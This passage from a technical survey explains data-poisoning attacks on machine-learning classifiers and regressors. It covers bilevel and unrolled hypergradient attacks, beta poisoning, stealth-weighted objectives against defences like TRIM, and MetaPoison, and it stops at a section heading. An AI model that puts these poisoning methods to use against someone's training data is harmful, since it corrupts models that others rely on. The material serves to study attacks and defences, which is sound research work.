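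Mehra and Hamm copied the figures in the unrolling column from the 2017 study by Muñoz-González and co-authors and did not rerun the attack. At the largest budget, that attack left accuracy 12 points higher than implicit differentiation did, so the earlier search seems to have missed a much stronger attack. However, the 2017 attack moved one poisoning point at a time, whereas the newer solvers adjusted all 47,000 or so pixel values together. The gap could come from joint optimisation, longer searches or the hypergradients themselves.

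In the indiscriminate attacks, the two solvers that Mehra and Hamm ran themselves differed by at most 1.2 points of accuracy. The settings of a single solver mattered more. When they started γ at 1, 10 or 100, the penalty method reduced accuracy to 73.4%, 67.6% or 72.0% respectively. At a budget of 6%, a poor starting weight therefore weakened the attack by about four to six points, while choosing the penalty method over implicit differentiation weakened it by less than one.

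In Mehra and Hamm's experiments on real data, the penalty method was roughly twice as fast as implicit differentiation. Unrolling has to store every intermediate set of parameters, while the other two methods store only the current set. Mehra and Hamm also tested the solvers on four small artificial problems with known solutions. Unrolling ended at wrong points with ten or fewer inner steps, but with 100 it converged on the problems with a well-behaved Hessian. When the Hessian had no inverse, only the penalty method reached a solution. On one such problem, 10,000 outer steps took 138 seconds with unrolling, 81 with implicit differentiation and 58 with the penalty method.

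### How accurately to train between steps

An attacker with a fixed amount of computation can take many outer steps with rough hypergradients or fewer steps with accurate ones. *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo, 2023) compared these strategies on a larger MNIST problem, again with a linear model, using 45,000 training images and 15,000 validation images. The attacker could move 9,000 of the training images (20%) by a Euclidean distance of at most 5 each. The labels did not change.

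Single-loop methods take one training step, update the poison and repeat. They rely on the poison changing slowly enough that one step keeps the model close to fully trained. Double-loop methods take many training steps before each update. Grazzi and colleagues gave every method the same budget of two million gradient and Hessian-product calculations on single examples. They tried 200 random settings for each method, chose the setting that did the most damage on the validation set, and then trained a fresh model on the poisoned data.

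| Method | Training steps per poison update | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| StocBiO | 418 | 76.8% |
| AmIGO | 155 | 78.0% |
| BSGM | 287 | 78.1% |
| ALSET†, full training set | 1 | 83.0% |
| ALSET†, random batches | 1 | 90.8% |
| ALSET, random batches | 1 | 90.9% |

The first two methods start each round of training from the previous parameters, while BSGM, which Grazzi and co-authors proposed, starts afresh. This made little difference. How fully the model was trained mattered more. ALSET used 85 steps to solve the linear system for the hypergradient and ALSET† used only one, but they ended within 0.2 points of each other. Solving the linear system more accurately apparently did not help when the model was far from trained. Using the full training set reduced the noise in each step and recovered about half of the lost damage.

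These results are for the best of 200 settings, so an attacker who tuned less carefully would do worse. StocBiO's ten best settings gave an average test accuracy of 80.0%, more than three points above the result for its best setting. The equal budget also gives a Hessian product no more weight than a gradient, although the product usually takes longer to compute.

### Accuracy that made no difference

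More precise gradient information does not always justify the extra computation. Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, attacked regression with both the LASSO and the ridge penalty. The attacker could change every training label, provided the squared changes added up to no more than 100, about 3% of the sum of the squared labels. The inputs stayed fixed.

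The damage in this problem is not a smooth function of the labels, because the LASSO penalty switches features on and off as the labels change, and the hypergradient can jump at each switch. The solver therefore computes hypergradients at several random points near the current poison and combines them into one direction. Its convergence proof requires at least one more point than there are training examples. Solla and Royset tested the solver on artificial datasets with 50 features, 100 training examples and 100 validation examples, using either 101 points, the minimum for the proof, or five. They repeated both versions after rewriting each model weight as the difference of two non-negative numbers.

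| Search | Time | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 101 samples | 34.3 s | 16.8 |
| 5 samples | 2.9 s | 17.0 |
| 101 samples, rewritten problem | 47.7 s | 16.0 |
| 5 samples, rewritten problem | 4.1 s | 16.1 |
| Best of 2,000 random attacks | 26.2 s | 11.3 |

Without poison the error was 8.48, so the optimised attacks roughly doubled it. Even the five-sample search did far more damage than random search, in about a ninth of the time. Rewriting the problem does not change which attacks are possible or how much damage each does, so the rewritten version's lower averages show that its search missed better attacks on at least some of the five datasets. With five samples, the shortfall averaged about 0.9. How far the original version fell short of the best possible attacks is unknown.

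None of these three comparisons certifies a global optimum. Mehra and Hamm, and Grazzi and colleagues, prove convergence towards points where a small change brings no first-order improvement, and Solla and Royset prove a comparable result for objectives with kinks. The weak local optimum at x = −0.477 in the original straight-line example would also meet this condition. A global guarantee is possible in some simpler cases. With the ridge penalty alone, the trained weights are a linear function of the labels, so an attacker who changes only labels maximises a convex quadratic function inside a ball. Standard methods can solve this nonconvex problem exactly.

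### Beta poisoning

A heuristic can also show that a solver's search is weak. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà and colleagues replaced the bilevel problem with one that depends on the data alone, which is to find where the examples of one class are most densely packed. Their attack, beta poisoning, places a point there and gives it the label of another class. A linear classifier's boundary is straight, so it cannot isolate a small region of mislabelled points. Enough of these points force the classifier to move its boundary or accept many errors.

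To measure density at a candidate point x, the attacker averages a similarity score over the validation examples xᵢ of the target class:

P(x) = average of exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / h).

The score is close to 1 for nearby examples and close to 0 for distant ones. h is the average distance between pairs of examples in the class. The attacker moves x by gradient ascent until P stops rising. The gradient involves no trained model, so the attacker has nothing to retrain. The attacker also needs no access to the victim's training set.

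Cinà and co-authors reduced the work further by building each poisoning point as a weighted sum of a few real examples, x = Σ βᵢxᵢ. The search adjusts only the weights β, which give the attack its name. On MNIST, 15 examples were enough, so the attacker optimised 15 numbers instead of 784 pixels. They used 30 examples for CIFAR-10, whose small colour photographs have 3,072 values each. They drew new random examples for each poisoning point and kept its pixels within the normal range.

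They compared the attack with bilevel attacks on SVMs and logistic regression. The MNIST tasks had 400 training images and the CIFAR-10 tasks had 300. At the largest budget, 25% of the clean set, the attacks created 100 poisoning points for MNIST and 75 for CIFAR-10. The table gives running times on the same processor for one pair of classes from each dataset, with the regularisation constant C set to 1.

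| Model and task | Bilevel attack | Beta poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, 4 against 0 | 123 s | 11 s |
| SVM, frog against ship | 116 s | 7 s |
| Logistic regression, 4 against 0 | 261 s | 11 s |
| Logistic regression, frog against ship | 16,851 s | 9 s |

The last bilevel attack took more than four and a half hours. Across the two-class experiments, beta poisoning was between about 6 and 2,600 times as fast as the bilevel attacks. Its effect on test accuracy was comparable to theirs. It did more damage when Cinà and co-authors weakened the models' regularisation by raising C to 100. They averaged the results over five runs.

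A perfect bilevel search should do at least as well as this heuristic on the search's own objective, because it could choose the same points. In a two-dimensional illustration, Cinà and co-authors found that the position with the highest validation loss was far from the densest part of the class. Beta poisoning does not aim for that position but still matched the bilevel attacks, probably because the bilevel searches also ended well below the best attack. Part of the result could also come from the choice of measure, since the bilevel attacks maximise validation loss while the comparison uses test accuracy, and a higher loss does not always mean more wrong answers.

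### Where the heuristic stops working

Beta poisoning suits an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy, can choose labels freely and can add many points. Density does not help an attacker change one chosen prediction. It also does not help when the poison must keep a correct-looking label, since the attack works by putting the wrong label on a typical example. The poison may therefore be easy to find, because most of a poisoning point's nearest neighbours should carry a different label.

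A bilevel search did better than another simple rule when the attacker faced tighter limits. Mehra and Hamm tested clean-label attacks on Koh and Liang's dog-and-fish classifier, in which only the final linear layer is trained. The attacker added one slightly altered image to make the model misclassify a chosen test image. The simple rule, called feature collision, makes the altered image resemble the target in the network's internal features while keeping its pixels close to the original. The bilevel attack kept a feature-collision term but also optimised the effect on the trained classifier. With the same limit on distortion, it succeeded on more targets. Bilevel search can therefore be worth the computation even for a linear model, if the attack has a precise goal and can change the data only slightly.

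Cinà and colleagues tested beta poisoning only on linear classifiers and left nonlinear ones to future work. Its success on linear classifiers does not show that it would work on deep networks. A large network can fit even randomly labelled training images, so it may fit the poisoning points and still classify most of their neighbours correctly.

Accurate training between steps is also harder to justify for deep networks. In the experiments of Grazzi et al., the inner problem had a single solution, and every additional training step brought the attacker closer to the model that the victim would obtain. A deep network's inner problem has no single solution, so hundreds of extra steps may only refine the hypergradient for a model that the victim never reaches.

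## Attacks with a second objective

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker cares only about the effect on the model, and the learner trains with fixed settings. In practice, learners adjust their settings to the data, and attackers may also want to avoid detection. Researchers can model either behaviour by adding a second objective to the outer problem. A group that began at Imperial College London has done both, first with a learner who retunes the model and later with an attacker who balances damage against detectability.

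### A learner who retunes

Regularisation adds a penalty on large parameters to the training loss. The L2 penalty is (e^λ/2)‖w‖², where w is the vector of parameters, and the L1 penalty, used in LASSO, is e^λ times the sum of the parameters' absolute values. The penalty's strength is written as e^λ to keep it positive. A stronger penalty holds the parameters closer to zero, so a few training examples usually move the model less. Training only finds the best w for a given λ, so the learner has to choose λ separately. Settings like λ are called hyperparameters.

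Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, studied a learner who chooses λ using a small set of trusted clean examples. The learner and the attacker then have separate goals in the outer problem:

minimise L(D_val, w*) over λ, and maximise A(D_target, w*) over all permitted D_p,

where w* is the w that minimises ℒ(D_tr ∪ D_p, λ, w).

D_target contains the examples whose predictions the attacker wants to affect. In the experiments, the attacker wants to lower overall accuracy and knows the trusted set, so it tries to raise the same validation loss that the learner tries to lower.

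The straight-line example shows why the best λ depends on the poison. Suppose the poisoning point is (x, 4) and the learner uses the L2 penalty. The slope is then

w = (5 + 4x) / (5 + x² + e^λ).

With x = 1 and no penalty, the slope is 1.5 and the validation loss is 0.125. A penalty with e^λ = 3 brings the slope back to 1. On clean data, the same penalty would flatten the line to a slope of 0.625, with a loss of 0.070. Regularisation does not help against the earlier attack at (3, −1), which already makes the line too flat. In that case, e^λ = 3 raises the loss from 0.367 to 0.389.

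### The joint search

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues start by copying random training examples, flipping their labels and substituting the copies for the originals. The labels stay fixed. In each iteration, they reset the model's parameters, train for a set number of steps, and unroll those steps to get two hypergradients, one for the poisoning points X_p and one for λ. They then update both:

X_p ← Π(X_p + a ∇_X L), λ ← Π(λ − a ∇_λ L).

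This is projected gradient ascent for the poison and descent for λ, with step size a and projection Π. In the straight-line example with x = 1 and λ = 0, the hypergradient is 0.058 for x and −0.052 for λ, so both x and λ increase.

The attacker adds poisoning points in batches. When the search for one batch ends, the attacker fixes its points, resets λ to its starting value, and begins searching for the next batch. This saves computation, but the attacker cannot improve earlier points once later ones are in place.

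### Error with fixed and retuned regularisation

The experiments used three two-class problems: 0 against 8 from MNIST, trousers against pullovers from Fashion-MNIST, and aeroplanes against frogs from CIFAR-10. Each had 5,000 training images and a trusted set of 500 images, or 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The attacker replaced up to 1,750 training images (35%), leaving 3,250 clean ones. Carnerero-Cano and co-authors averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. Logistic regression showed the same pattern with L1 and L2 penalties.

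| Regularisation | Test error without poison | Test error as poison increases |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Rises sharply |
| Fixed, tuned on clean data | Low | Rises sharply |
| Fixed, very strong | Higher, especially on CIFAR-10 | Rises moderately |
| Retuned on the trusted set | About the same as with none | Rises moderately, close to the very strong setting at large budgets |

As the attacker added poison, the retuned λ rose and then levelled off. Without regularisation, the poison made the model's parameters larger, a change that a penalty can counteract.

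A fixed regularisation strength can therefore make a learner look more or less vulnerable than it is. If the strength is too weak for the amount of poison, the attack looks more damaging than it would be against a learner who retunes. If it is very strong, the model looks robust but makes more errors on clean data. An earlier version of the work, *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021), criticises the 2015 attack on LASSO and ridge regression on these grounds and advises organisations that train on untrusted data to readjust their hyperparameters regularly. Solla and Royset still treat both of their penalties as fixed and known, so the doubling of error in their experiments applies to a learner who does not adjust them.

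The criticism depends on the learner having trusted data. Many learners tune λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training set and tests on it. If the training set contains poison, the held-out parts do too, and the chosen λ may help the attacker. In that case, the older, more pessimistic results could still be about right.

With retuning, a smaller trusted set gave lower test error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but higher error on CIFAR-10. The attacker in these experiments also sees the trusted set, and the poison is less likely to overfit a larger one. Retuning reduced the damage for every trusted-set size tested.

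Regularisation also made feature selection more stable. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared the pixels with the largest weights before and after poisoning, correcting for the overlap expected by chance. The overlap shrank as poison increased, and it shrank most without regularisation. Retuning λ generally gave less stable features than a very strong penalty, because retuning selects λ to reduce error rather than to keep the same features.

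### Deep networks

The neural networks had two hidden layers, with 25,393 parameters for the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tasks and 198,785 for CIFAR-10. The attacker does not know the victim's random initial parameters, so the search drew new ones for every update to find poisoning data that works across many initialisations.

Regularisation reduced the damage more in the networks than in logistic regression. Carnerero-Cano and co-authors suggest that a network's flexible boundary gives the attacker more room to manipulate it, so limiting that flexibility matters more. They also tried a separate λ for each layer. Test error was about the same as with a single λ, but the λ values rose faster in the later layers, which suggests that the poison had more effect there. At the largest budgets, the λ values became more similar across layers.

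### Whether low damage means robustness

The joint search may make retuning look more effective than it is, because the search can stop at a poor solution for the attacker. In the straight-line example, let x range from −3 to 3 and start from x = 1 and λ = 0. Small, equal steps lead to a point near x = 1.5 with e^λ at about 3.8, where the slope is 1 and the validation loss is zero. Both hypergradients are zero there, so the search stops and the attack appears to have failed. However, a poisoning point at (−3, 4) gives a negative slope and a loss above 0.5 for every λ the learner could choose.

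The experiments on images cannot rule this out. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that their method may find only local solutions. At large budgets, they report a small gap between the networks with a retuned λ and those with a very strong fixed λ. They attribute it to nonconvexity, which may have led the search to a poor λ. The attacker's half of the search could fail for the same reason, and the reported damage would then be too low.

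The order of moves also matters. In the minimax form of the problem, the learner commits to λ and the attacker responds. In practice, the attacker usually poisons the data before the learner tunes λ. If both sides could find their best choices, the learner would do at least as well on the trusted set by moving second as by moving first. The minimax formula can therefore underestimate the learner's performance, although the imperfect search may overestimate it.

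### Damage against detectability

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker the second objective of avoiding detection, because the attack achieves nothing if the learner notices the poison and discards the training set. An attacker may therefore accept less damage per poisoning point and use more points. According to the study, this is realistic when the data come from many identical sensors, because an attacker who can compromise one can often compromise others with little extra effort.

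The attacker maximises

αL − (1 − α)R,

where L is the validation error and R is a detectability risk, a score for how suspicious the poison would look to someone with a model trained on clean data. At α = 1 only damage counts, and at α = 0.1 the attacker mostly tries to avoid detection. The search adjusts both the inputs and the labels of the poisoning points.

L and R can differ greatly in size. If L is around 0.5 and R is around 50, then at α = 0.6 the damage contributes 0.3 and the risk contributes 20, so the search almost ignores the damage. In an artificial example without normalisation, the poison jumped from obvious outliers at α = 1 to ordinary-looking points at α = 0.6. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore divide R by the highest risk that any batch reaches in an attack at α = 1, and L by the model's validation error just before the current batch. With this normalisation, the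 poison moved gradually towards the clean data as α fell.

Even with the normalised α, the amount of added error needed to justify a given risk changes as the attack proceeds. If earlier batches have doubled the validation error, the next batch must add twice as much error to justify the same risk. A weighted sum can also miss some trade-offs between two goals at every weight, so a sweep over α may not find every useful attack.

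### The defences tested

The researchers attacked linear regression on data about loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances, with 253 to 9,868 training examples. They also attacked small neural networks on the loan and heart-disease data. Poison made up as much as 45% of the training set, equal to 82% of the number of clean examples left in it. Without a defence, test error rose with α, so stealthier attacks did less damage. The networks had higher errors than the linear models.

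Besides TRIM and Proda, the defences included Huber regression, which gives less weight to large errors; SEVER, which removes points whose gradients stand out; and DUTI, which uses a small trusted set to find harmful examples. The attacker did not know which defence the learner would use and optimised the poison against an unprotected model.

The study measures each defence by its gain, the percentage by which it reduces test error under the same attack. A negative gain means the learner would have done better with no defence. For attacks at α = 0.1, most defences had a negative gain. Even at α = 1, some helped only when poison made up less than about 15% of the training set. TRIM performed much better in the 2018 study, but the poison there was not designed to avoid detection.

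A stealthy attack with a negative gain can still do less harm overall than an attack at α = 1. Suppose an attack at α = 1 raises the error to 0.50 and a defence halves it to 0.25. If a stealthy attack raises the error to only 0.15 and the defence makes it 20% worse, the final error is 0.18, still below 0.25. Some of the negative gains could come from the defences' settings. The defences that need a rejection rate discarded 40% of the training data at every budget, so at small budgets most of the discarded points were clean.

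A defence that removes points with large errors can also fail because there is too much poison. In the straight-line example, one poisoning point at (3, −1) has a squared error of 2.04 on the poisoned model, against an average of 1.84 for the clean points. Two copies of the point move the line so far that the poison's error falls to 0.76 and the clean average rises to 2.72. A filter would then discard the clean points first. *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning* (Carnerero Cano, 2024) introduces the term "poisonability" for the number of poisoning points at which the two averages become equal, and calculates it for linear regression.

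The 2026 study proposes BayesClean, a defence that uses a Bayesian linear model to give each prediction a range of uncertainty. Poison that does not fit the clean data raises the model's noise estimate and widens this range. BayesClean removes points that fall too far from the prediction relative to the range, so it needs neither a trusted set nor a guess at the amount of poison. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poison when it made up about 24% of the training set, even when given the exact number of poisoning points, while BayesClean still filtered it out at 30%. On the real data, BayesClean was competitive with the other defences at small budgets and better than most of them once poison exceeded 20–30%. DUTI also did well, except on the house prices. These tests do not show how BayesClean would perform against an attacker who optimised the poison against it.

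### What the second objective costs

Retuning λ adds very little computation to the attack. Each MNIST batch has 350 images, or 274,400 pixel values to optimise, and λ adds one more value. The same backward pass through training gives the hypergradients for both the pixels and λ. Most of the computation is in the repeated training. The attack on the MNIST network made 180 updates per batch with 700 training steps each, so five batches took 630,000 steps, all on the full training set. Storing every set of parameters from one 800-step training run of the CIFAR-10 network would take about 640 megabytes.

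The stealth objective requires more computation because normalising it takes a complete attack at α = 1 first, so a single stealthy attack needs two searches. For the linear model of loan rates, each search takes 21,600 training steps, which is still modest.

The hypergradients in both studies were unusually precise because the attacker unrolled as many steps as the victim would later take, with the same step size. An attacker who did not know the victim's training schedule would not have this advantage.

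Neither study tests an attacker who avoids detection against a learner who retunes the regularisation strength. The 2026 experiments used no regularisation because tuning on clean data had given a strength close to zero. The 2023 study showed that a strength chosen on clean data can be far too weak once the data contain poison, so the stealthy attacks might have done less damage if the learner had retuned on a trusted set.

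## Back-gradient optimisation and the first attempt on a deep network

The studies of retuning and stealth both computed their hypergradients by unrolling, a method that Muñoz-González and colleagues brought to poisoning in 2017. Unrolling needs only training steps that change the parameters smoothly, so the attacker can stop training early and differentiate through the steps taken so far, whereas implicit differentiation needs a fully trained model. Muñoz-González and colleagues used unrolling against spam filters, malware detectors and digit classifiers, and then made the first attempt to poison a deep network through all its layers at once.

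### Going backwards through training

Suppose the model trains by gradient descent for T steps with step size η, so that each step is w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇_w ℒ(w_t). The poisoning point x is part of the training data and affects every step. After the last step, the attacker works back to the first while updating two quantities. One is p, the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the weights at the current stage. The other is q, the part of the hypergradient collected so far. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) sets out the calculation clearly. It starts with p = ∇_w L(w_T) and q = 0, and for each step, from last to first, it computes

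q ← q − η (∇ₓ∇_w ℒ(w_t)) p,

p ← p − η (∇²_w ℒ(w_t)) p.

The first line adds the direct effect of x on that step. The second line converts the sensitivity to the weights after the step into the sensitivity to the weights before it. As with conjugate gradients, the attacker never has to form the Hessian.

In the straight-line example with x = 1, three steps of size 0.1 from w = 0 give weights of 0.4, 0.56 and 0.624. The backward pass then runs as follows.

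| Step | Weight before the step | p after the step | Amount added to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.56 | −0.376 | 0.080 |
| Second | 0.4 | −0.150 | 0.027 |
| First | 0 | −0.060 | 0.006 |

The total is 0.113, compared with 0.130 for the fully trained model.

The attacker could instead carry dw/dx forward during training, without revisiting earlier weights. But for an image of 784 pixels and a network of 450,000 parameters, dw/dx has about 353 million entries and takes up 1.4 gigabytes. Mehra and Hamm calculate that this method's running time also grows in proportion to the number of values the attacker optimises, whereas the backward method's running time is proportional to T alone.

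### Rebuilding the earlier weights

The backward pass needs the weights from every training step, in reverse order. Storing them is easy for a small model, since a logistic regression that classifies ten digits has 7,850 parameters and 60 steps take up less than 2 megabytes. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, considered a network with a gigabyte of parameters and tens of thousands of updates, which would require tens of terabytes. They proposed running training in reverse and recomputing each set of weights when the backward pass needs it. Their aim was to tune hyperparameters, but they also used the method to optimise ten training images, initially blank, so that a model trained on them would perform well. A poisoning attacker does the same calculation to make the trained model perform badly.

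Gradient descent with momentum, which carries a velocity v from step to step, is easy to reverse. Each step computes the gradient g, replaces v with γv − (1 − γ)g, and then adds αv to the weights, where γ and α are constants. To undo a step, the attacker subtracts αv to recover the earlier weights, computes g at those weights, and solves for the earlier velocity, which requires dividing by γ.

Plain gradient descent is harder to undo because the step used the gradient at w_t, which the attacker is trying to recover. The pseudocode that Muñoz-González and colleagues published uses the gradient at w_{t+1} instead. In the example, starting from 0.624, this gives 0.598, 0.557 and 0.492, while the true weights were 0.56, 0.4 and 0. The error in a single reversed step is proportional to η², so smaller steps reduce it, but the errors build up.

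Even an exact formula is numerically fragile. In the example, each training step replaces w with 0.4w + 0.4. Undoing the step means dividing by 0.4, which multiplies any rounding error by 2.5. After 60 reversed steps, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to about 75 million. This happens because training brings different starting points together at the same minimum, so the final weights hold very little information about the path.

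Momentum does not avoid this, since γ is less than 1 and each reversed step divides by it. Maclaurin and colleagues report that simple reversal "fails utterly" in practice. They solved the problem by saving the digits that each multiplication by γ discards. With γ = 0.98, this takes an average of 0.029 bits per parameter per step, about a thousandth of the memory for a 32-bit number. The 2017 pseudocode keeps no such record, so its accuracy depends on short training runs and small steps. One could also store some of the training states and replay the steps between them.

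### What short training runs save and distort

The attacker retrains the model after every update to the poisoning points, so shorter training runs save a lot of computation. Muñoz-González and co-authors used between 60 and 200 steps, depending on the model. The hypergradient is correct for a model trained for that many steps, but the victim will usually train for longer.

The bias can be severe when T is very small. In the straight-line example at x = −2, the true hypergradient is −0.052, but one training step gives an estimate of +0.03. A second step changes the estimate to −0.039, which has the right sign.

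More steps can also make the estimate worse before they make it better. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026) explain in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* that early steps add errors because their derivatives are computed at weights still far from the minimum. Suppose training in the example starts from w = 5, with x = 1. The true dw/dx is −0.389, but the estimate is −1.1 after one step, −1.02 after two and −0.78 after three. An estimate of zero, which assumes that the poison has no effect on the weights, would be as close as the three-step estimate. Mehmood and co-authors recommend leaving the early steps out of the differentiation, which also saves memory. In the example, leaving out the first step improves the three-step estimate from −0.78 to −0.60. Starting each training run from the previous weights has a similar effect.

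A different shortcut is to train the model fully but go back through only the last K steps. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (2018) proves that the bias shrinks exponentially as K grows, provided the training loss curves upwards in every direction around the solution. In the example, the last five steps supply 99% of the hypergradient. If the curvature were 0.01 instead of 6, they would supply only 0.5%, because the influence of earlier steps would fade much more slowly. Neural networks often have nearly flat directions, and *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) warns that a small K causes significant bias in large problems.

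Experiments on tuning learning rates show that short horizons can mislead in real networks. On a small two-layer network, *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) found that the sum of heavily truncated gradients pointed broadly away from the true gradient. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, found that looking 100 steps ahead made learning rates too small by several orders of magnitude. Poison may behave differently from a learning rate, so these results make it plausible, but do not show, that the gradients in the 2017 attack pointed in a wrong direction. Muñoz-González and colleagues chose T to keep the hypergradients stable and reported no comparison with exact values.

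### Damage to spam filters and digit classifiers

The spam experiments used Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails described by the presence or absence of 54 words. Muñoz-González and co-authors trained on 100 emails, used 400 for validation and added up to 20 poisoning points, each a copy of a training email with its label flipped. When poison made up 15% of the poisoned training set, or about 18 points, the error averaged over ten random splits reached about 30% for two linear classifiers and about 25% for a neural network with one hidden layer of ten neurons. On a second task, separating ransomware from harmless programs, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models.

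The same experiments tested whether poison optimised against one model also harms another. Poison made for one linear classifier harmed the other about as much, and did noticeable but smaller damage to the small network. Poison made for the network had much less effect on the linear models. An attacker who did not know the victim's model would therefore have done better with a linear surrogate in these tests.

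On MNIST, the target was a logistic regression that classified all ten digits and was trained on 1,000 images. Adding 60 poisoning points almost doubled its error. The extra errors were spread across the digits, although the digit 5 was easier to disrupt than most. Mehra and Hamm tried newer solvers in this setting that did much more damage, and truncation may be one reason for the difference. They first trained the model on clean data for 5,000 passes and then took 20 training steps between updates, so their search began near a trained model. They also optimised the poisoning points jointly, which makes the effect of the starting weights hard to isolate.

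### Choosing which errors the model makes

With more than two classes, an attacker may care which wrong answer the model gives. Muñoz-González and colleagues call an attack error-generic if the attacker accepts any error and error-specific if the attacker wants a particular one. This distinction is separate from which inputs the attacker targets. For example, an attacker could want one user's emails misclassified in any way, or everyone's emails misclassified in one particular way.

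In an error-specific attack, the attacker relabels the validation examples with the classes they want the model to predict, then minimises the loss on those labels. Examples they want classified correctly can keep their true labels. In the digit experiment, the attacker wanted eights classified as threes, so the validation set contained only eights labelled 3. The poisoning points began as threes and eights with their labels swapped.

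Forty poisoning points, just under 4% of the poisoned training set, raised the error on eights from about 20% to 50%. Most of the misclassified eights were labelled as threes. The error on threes rose slightly, and the other digits were almost unaffected. The attacker could choose the type of mistake quite precisely, although half of the eights were still classified correctly. The objective gave no weight to the other digits, so they probably stayed stable because the poisoning points were all threes and eights.

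### Ten poisoning points against a convolutional network

The last experiment was an attack on a convolutional network, which applies small filters at every position in an image. The network had more than 450,000 parameters, and the attacker differentiated through the training of all of them, whereas Koh and Liang had trained only the last layer.

Muñoz-González and co-authors restricted the task to the digits 1, 5 and 6. They used 1,000 training images, 2,000 each for validation and testing, and five random splits. The attacker added ten poisoning points (1% of the training set size) and optimised them one at a time in two passes. To reduce the number of training runs, they used a line search to set the size of each move.

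| Model | Ten random label flips | Ten optimised points |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | No substantial effect | Slight rise in error, not significant |
| Logistic regression | Error rose from 2% to 2.1% | Error rose from 2% to 4.3% |

The images optimised for the network looked the same as the originals, while those optimised for logistic regression had visibly changed. Poison made for logistic regression had no effect on the network. Poison made for the network affected logistic regression about as much as random label flips, as expected, since the images had barely changed.

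### A resilient network or a weak attack

Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that deep networks may be more resilient to small amounts of poison, and say that this needs a fuller evaluation. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2017 attacks on neural networks as ineffective, with accuracy losses below 1%. That description fits the convolutional network but not the small spam network, whose error reached 25%.

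The comparison with logistic regression gives some support for resilience. Both models faced the same number of poisoning points, the same amount of data and the same one-at-a-time search, yet the error of logistic regression more than doubled. These shared conditions can explain the difference only if they affect the two models unequally. The failed transfer, in which ten points that harmed logistic regression had no effect on the network, is also informative because it does not depend on the network's hypergradients. However, those points were designed to move a straight boundary, and a flexible network could fit them without changing its predictions elsewhere.

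Truncated training could well have affected the models unequally. Even a short run brings the attacker's logistic regression closer to the victim's, but it does not necessarily do the same for the network, and Muñoz-González and co-authors do not report how many steps they unrolled for the network. The images barely changed, which is consistent with a search that stalled early but does not prove it. Koh and Liang reversed predictions with changes too small to see, although those changes had a large effect on the model.

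Moving the points one at a time could also have missed combinations that work only together. The small training set is a less convincing explanation for the failure, because a single example usually has more influence when there are fewer others. But it does limit how far the result applies to networks trained on much more data.

The number of points is probably the most important limitation. Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, ran the back-gradient attack with poison making up 10% of the training data. They attacked two networks, one with a single hidden layer of ten neurons and one with two convolutional layers, using 100 training images for two-class tasks and 300 for three-class tasks. The table shows average test accuracy over five runs, and "small network" refers to the one with ten neurons.

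| Task | Small network, no poison | Small network, label flips | Small network, optimised poison | Convolutional network, optimised poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 99% | 91% | 86% | 95% |
| Digits 1, 5 and 6 | 96% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 100% | 92% | 92% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST, three classes | 98% | 92% | 92% | 94% |

Müller and colleagues say their results confirm that convolutional networks are more resilient, which holds on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, which used the digits 1, 5 and 6 as in 2017, the convolutional network did slightly worse than the small one. Its accuracy recovered to 95% after a defence removed most of the poison, so the attack had probably lowered it by about nine percentage points. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also damaged networks with two hidden layers, using hundreds of poisoning points that they optimised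 in batches.

It is less certain how much of this damage came from the optimisation. Müller and colleagues attacked the small network on seven datasets. Optimised poison produced a higher test loss than label flips on five of them, but lower accuracy on only three. The optimisation raised the loss as intended, but often by increasing it on examples the network already misclassified. Müller and colleagues report no results with label flips alone for the convolutional network, so the wrong labels could account for most of its lost accuracy.

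## MetaPoison and the misclassification of one chosen image

The 2017 attack on a convolutional network tried to raise the error on all test images and barely changed it. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) aimed only to make the network misclassify one chosen test image, for example by labelling a particular photograph of a bird as a dog. It was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks that the victim trains from scratch, and it used a hypergradient computed over only the next two training steps.

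### The objective and the limits on each image

Write x_t for the target image, y_adv for the wrong label that the attacker wants, X_c for the clean training images and X_p for the altered ones. The attack takes this form:

minimise L_adv(x_t, y_adv; w*) over all permitted X_p,

where w* is again the result of training on all the data, X_c ∪ X_p.

The adversarial loss L_adv is negative when the model gives the target image the wrong label y_adv, and positive when it gives any other label. The attacker cannot change the target image.

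Each poisoning point is a real training image x changed in two ways, written f(x) + δ. The function f shifts the image's colours by at most 0.04 in each colour coordinate, and δ adjusts each pixel value separately by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. These changes are small enough that an altered image of a dog still looks like the same dog to a person.

### Two steps ahead from 24 stages of training

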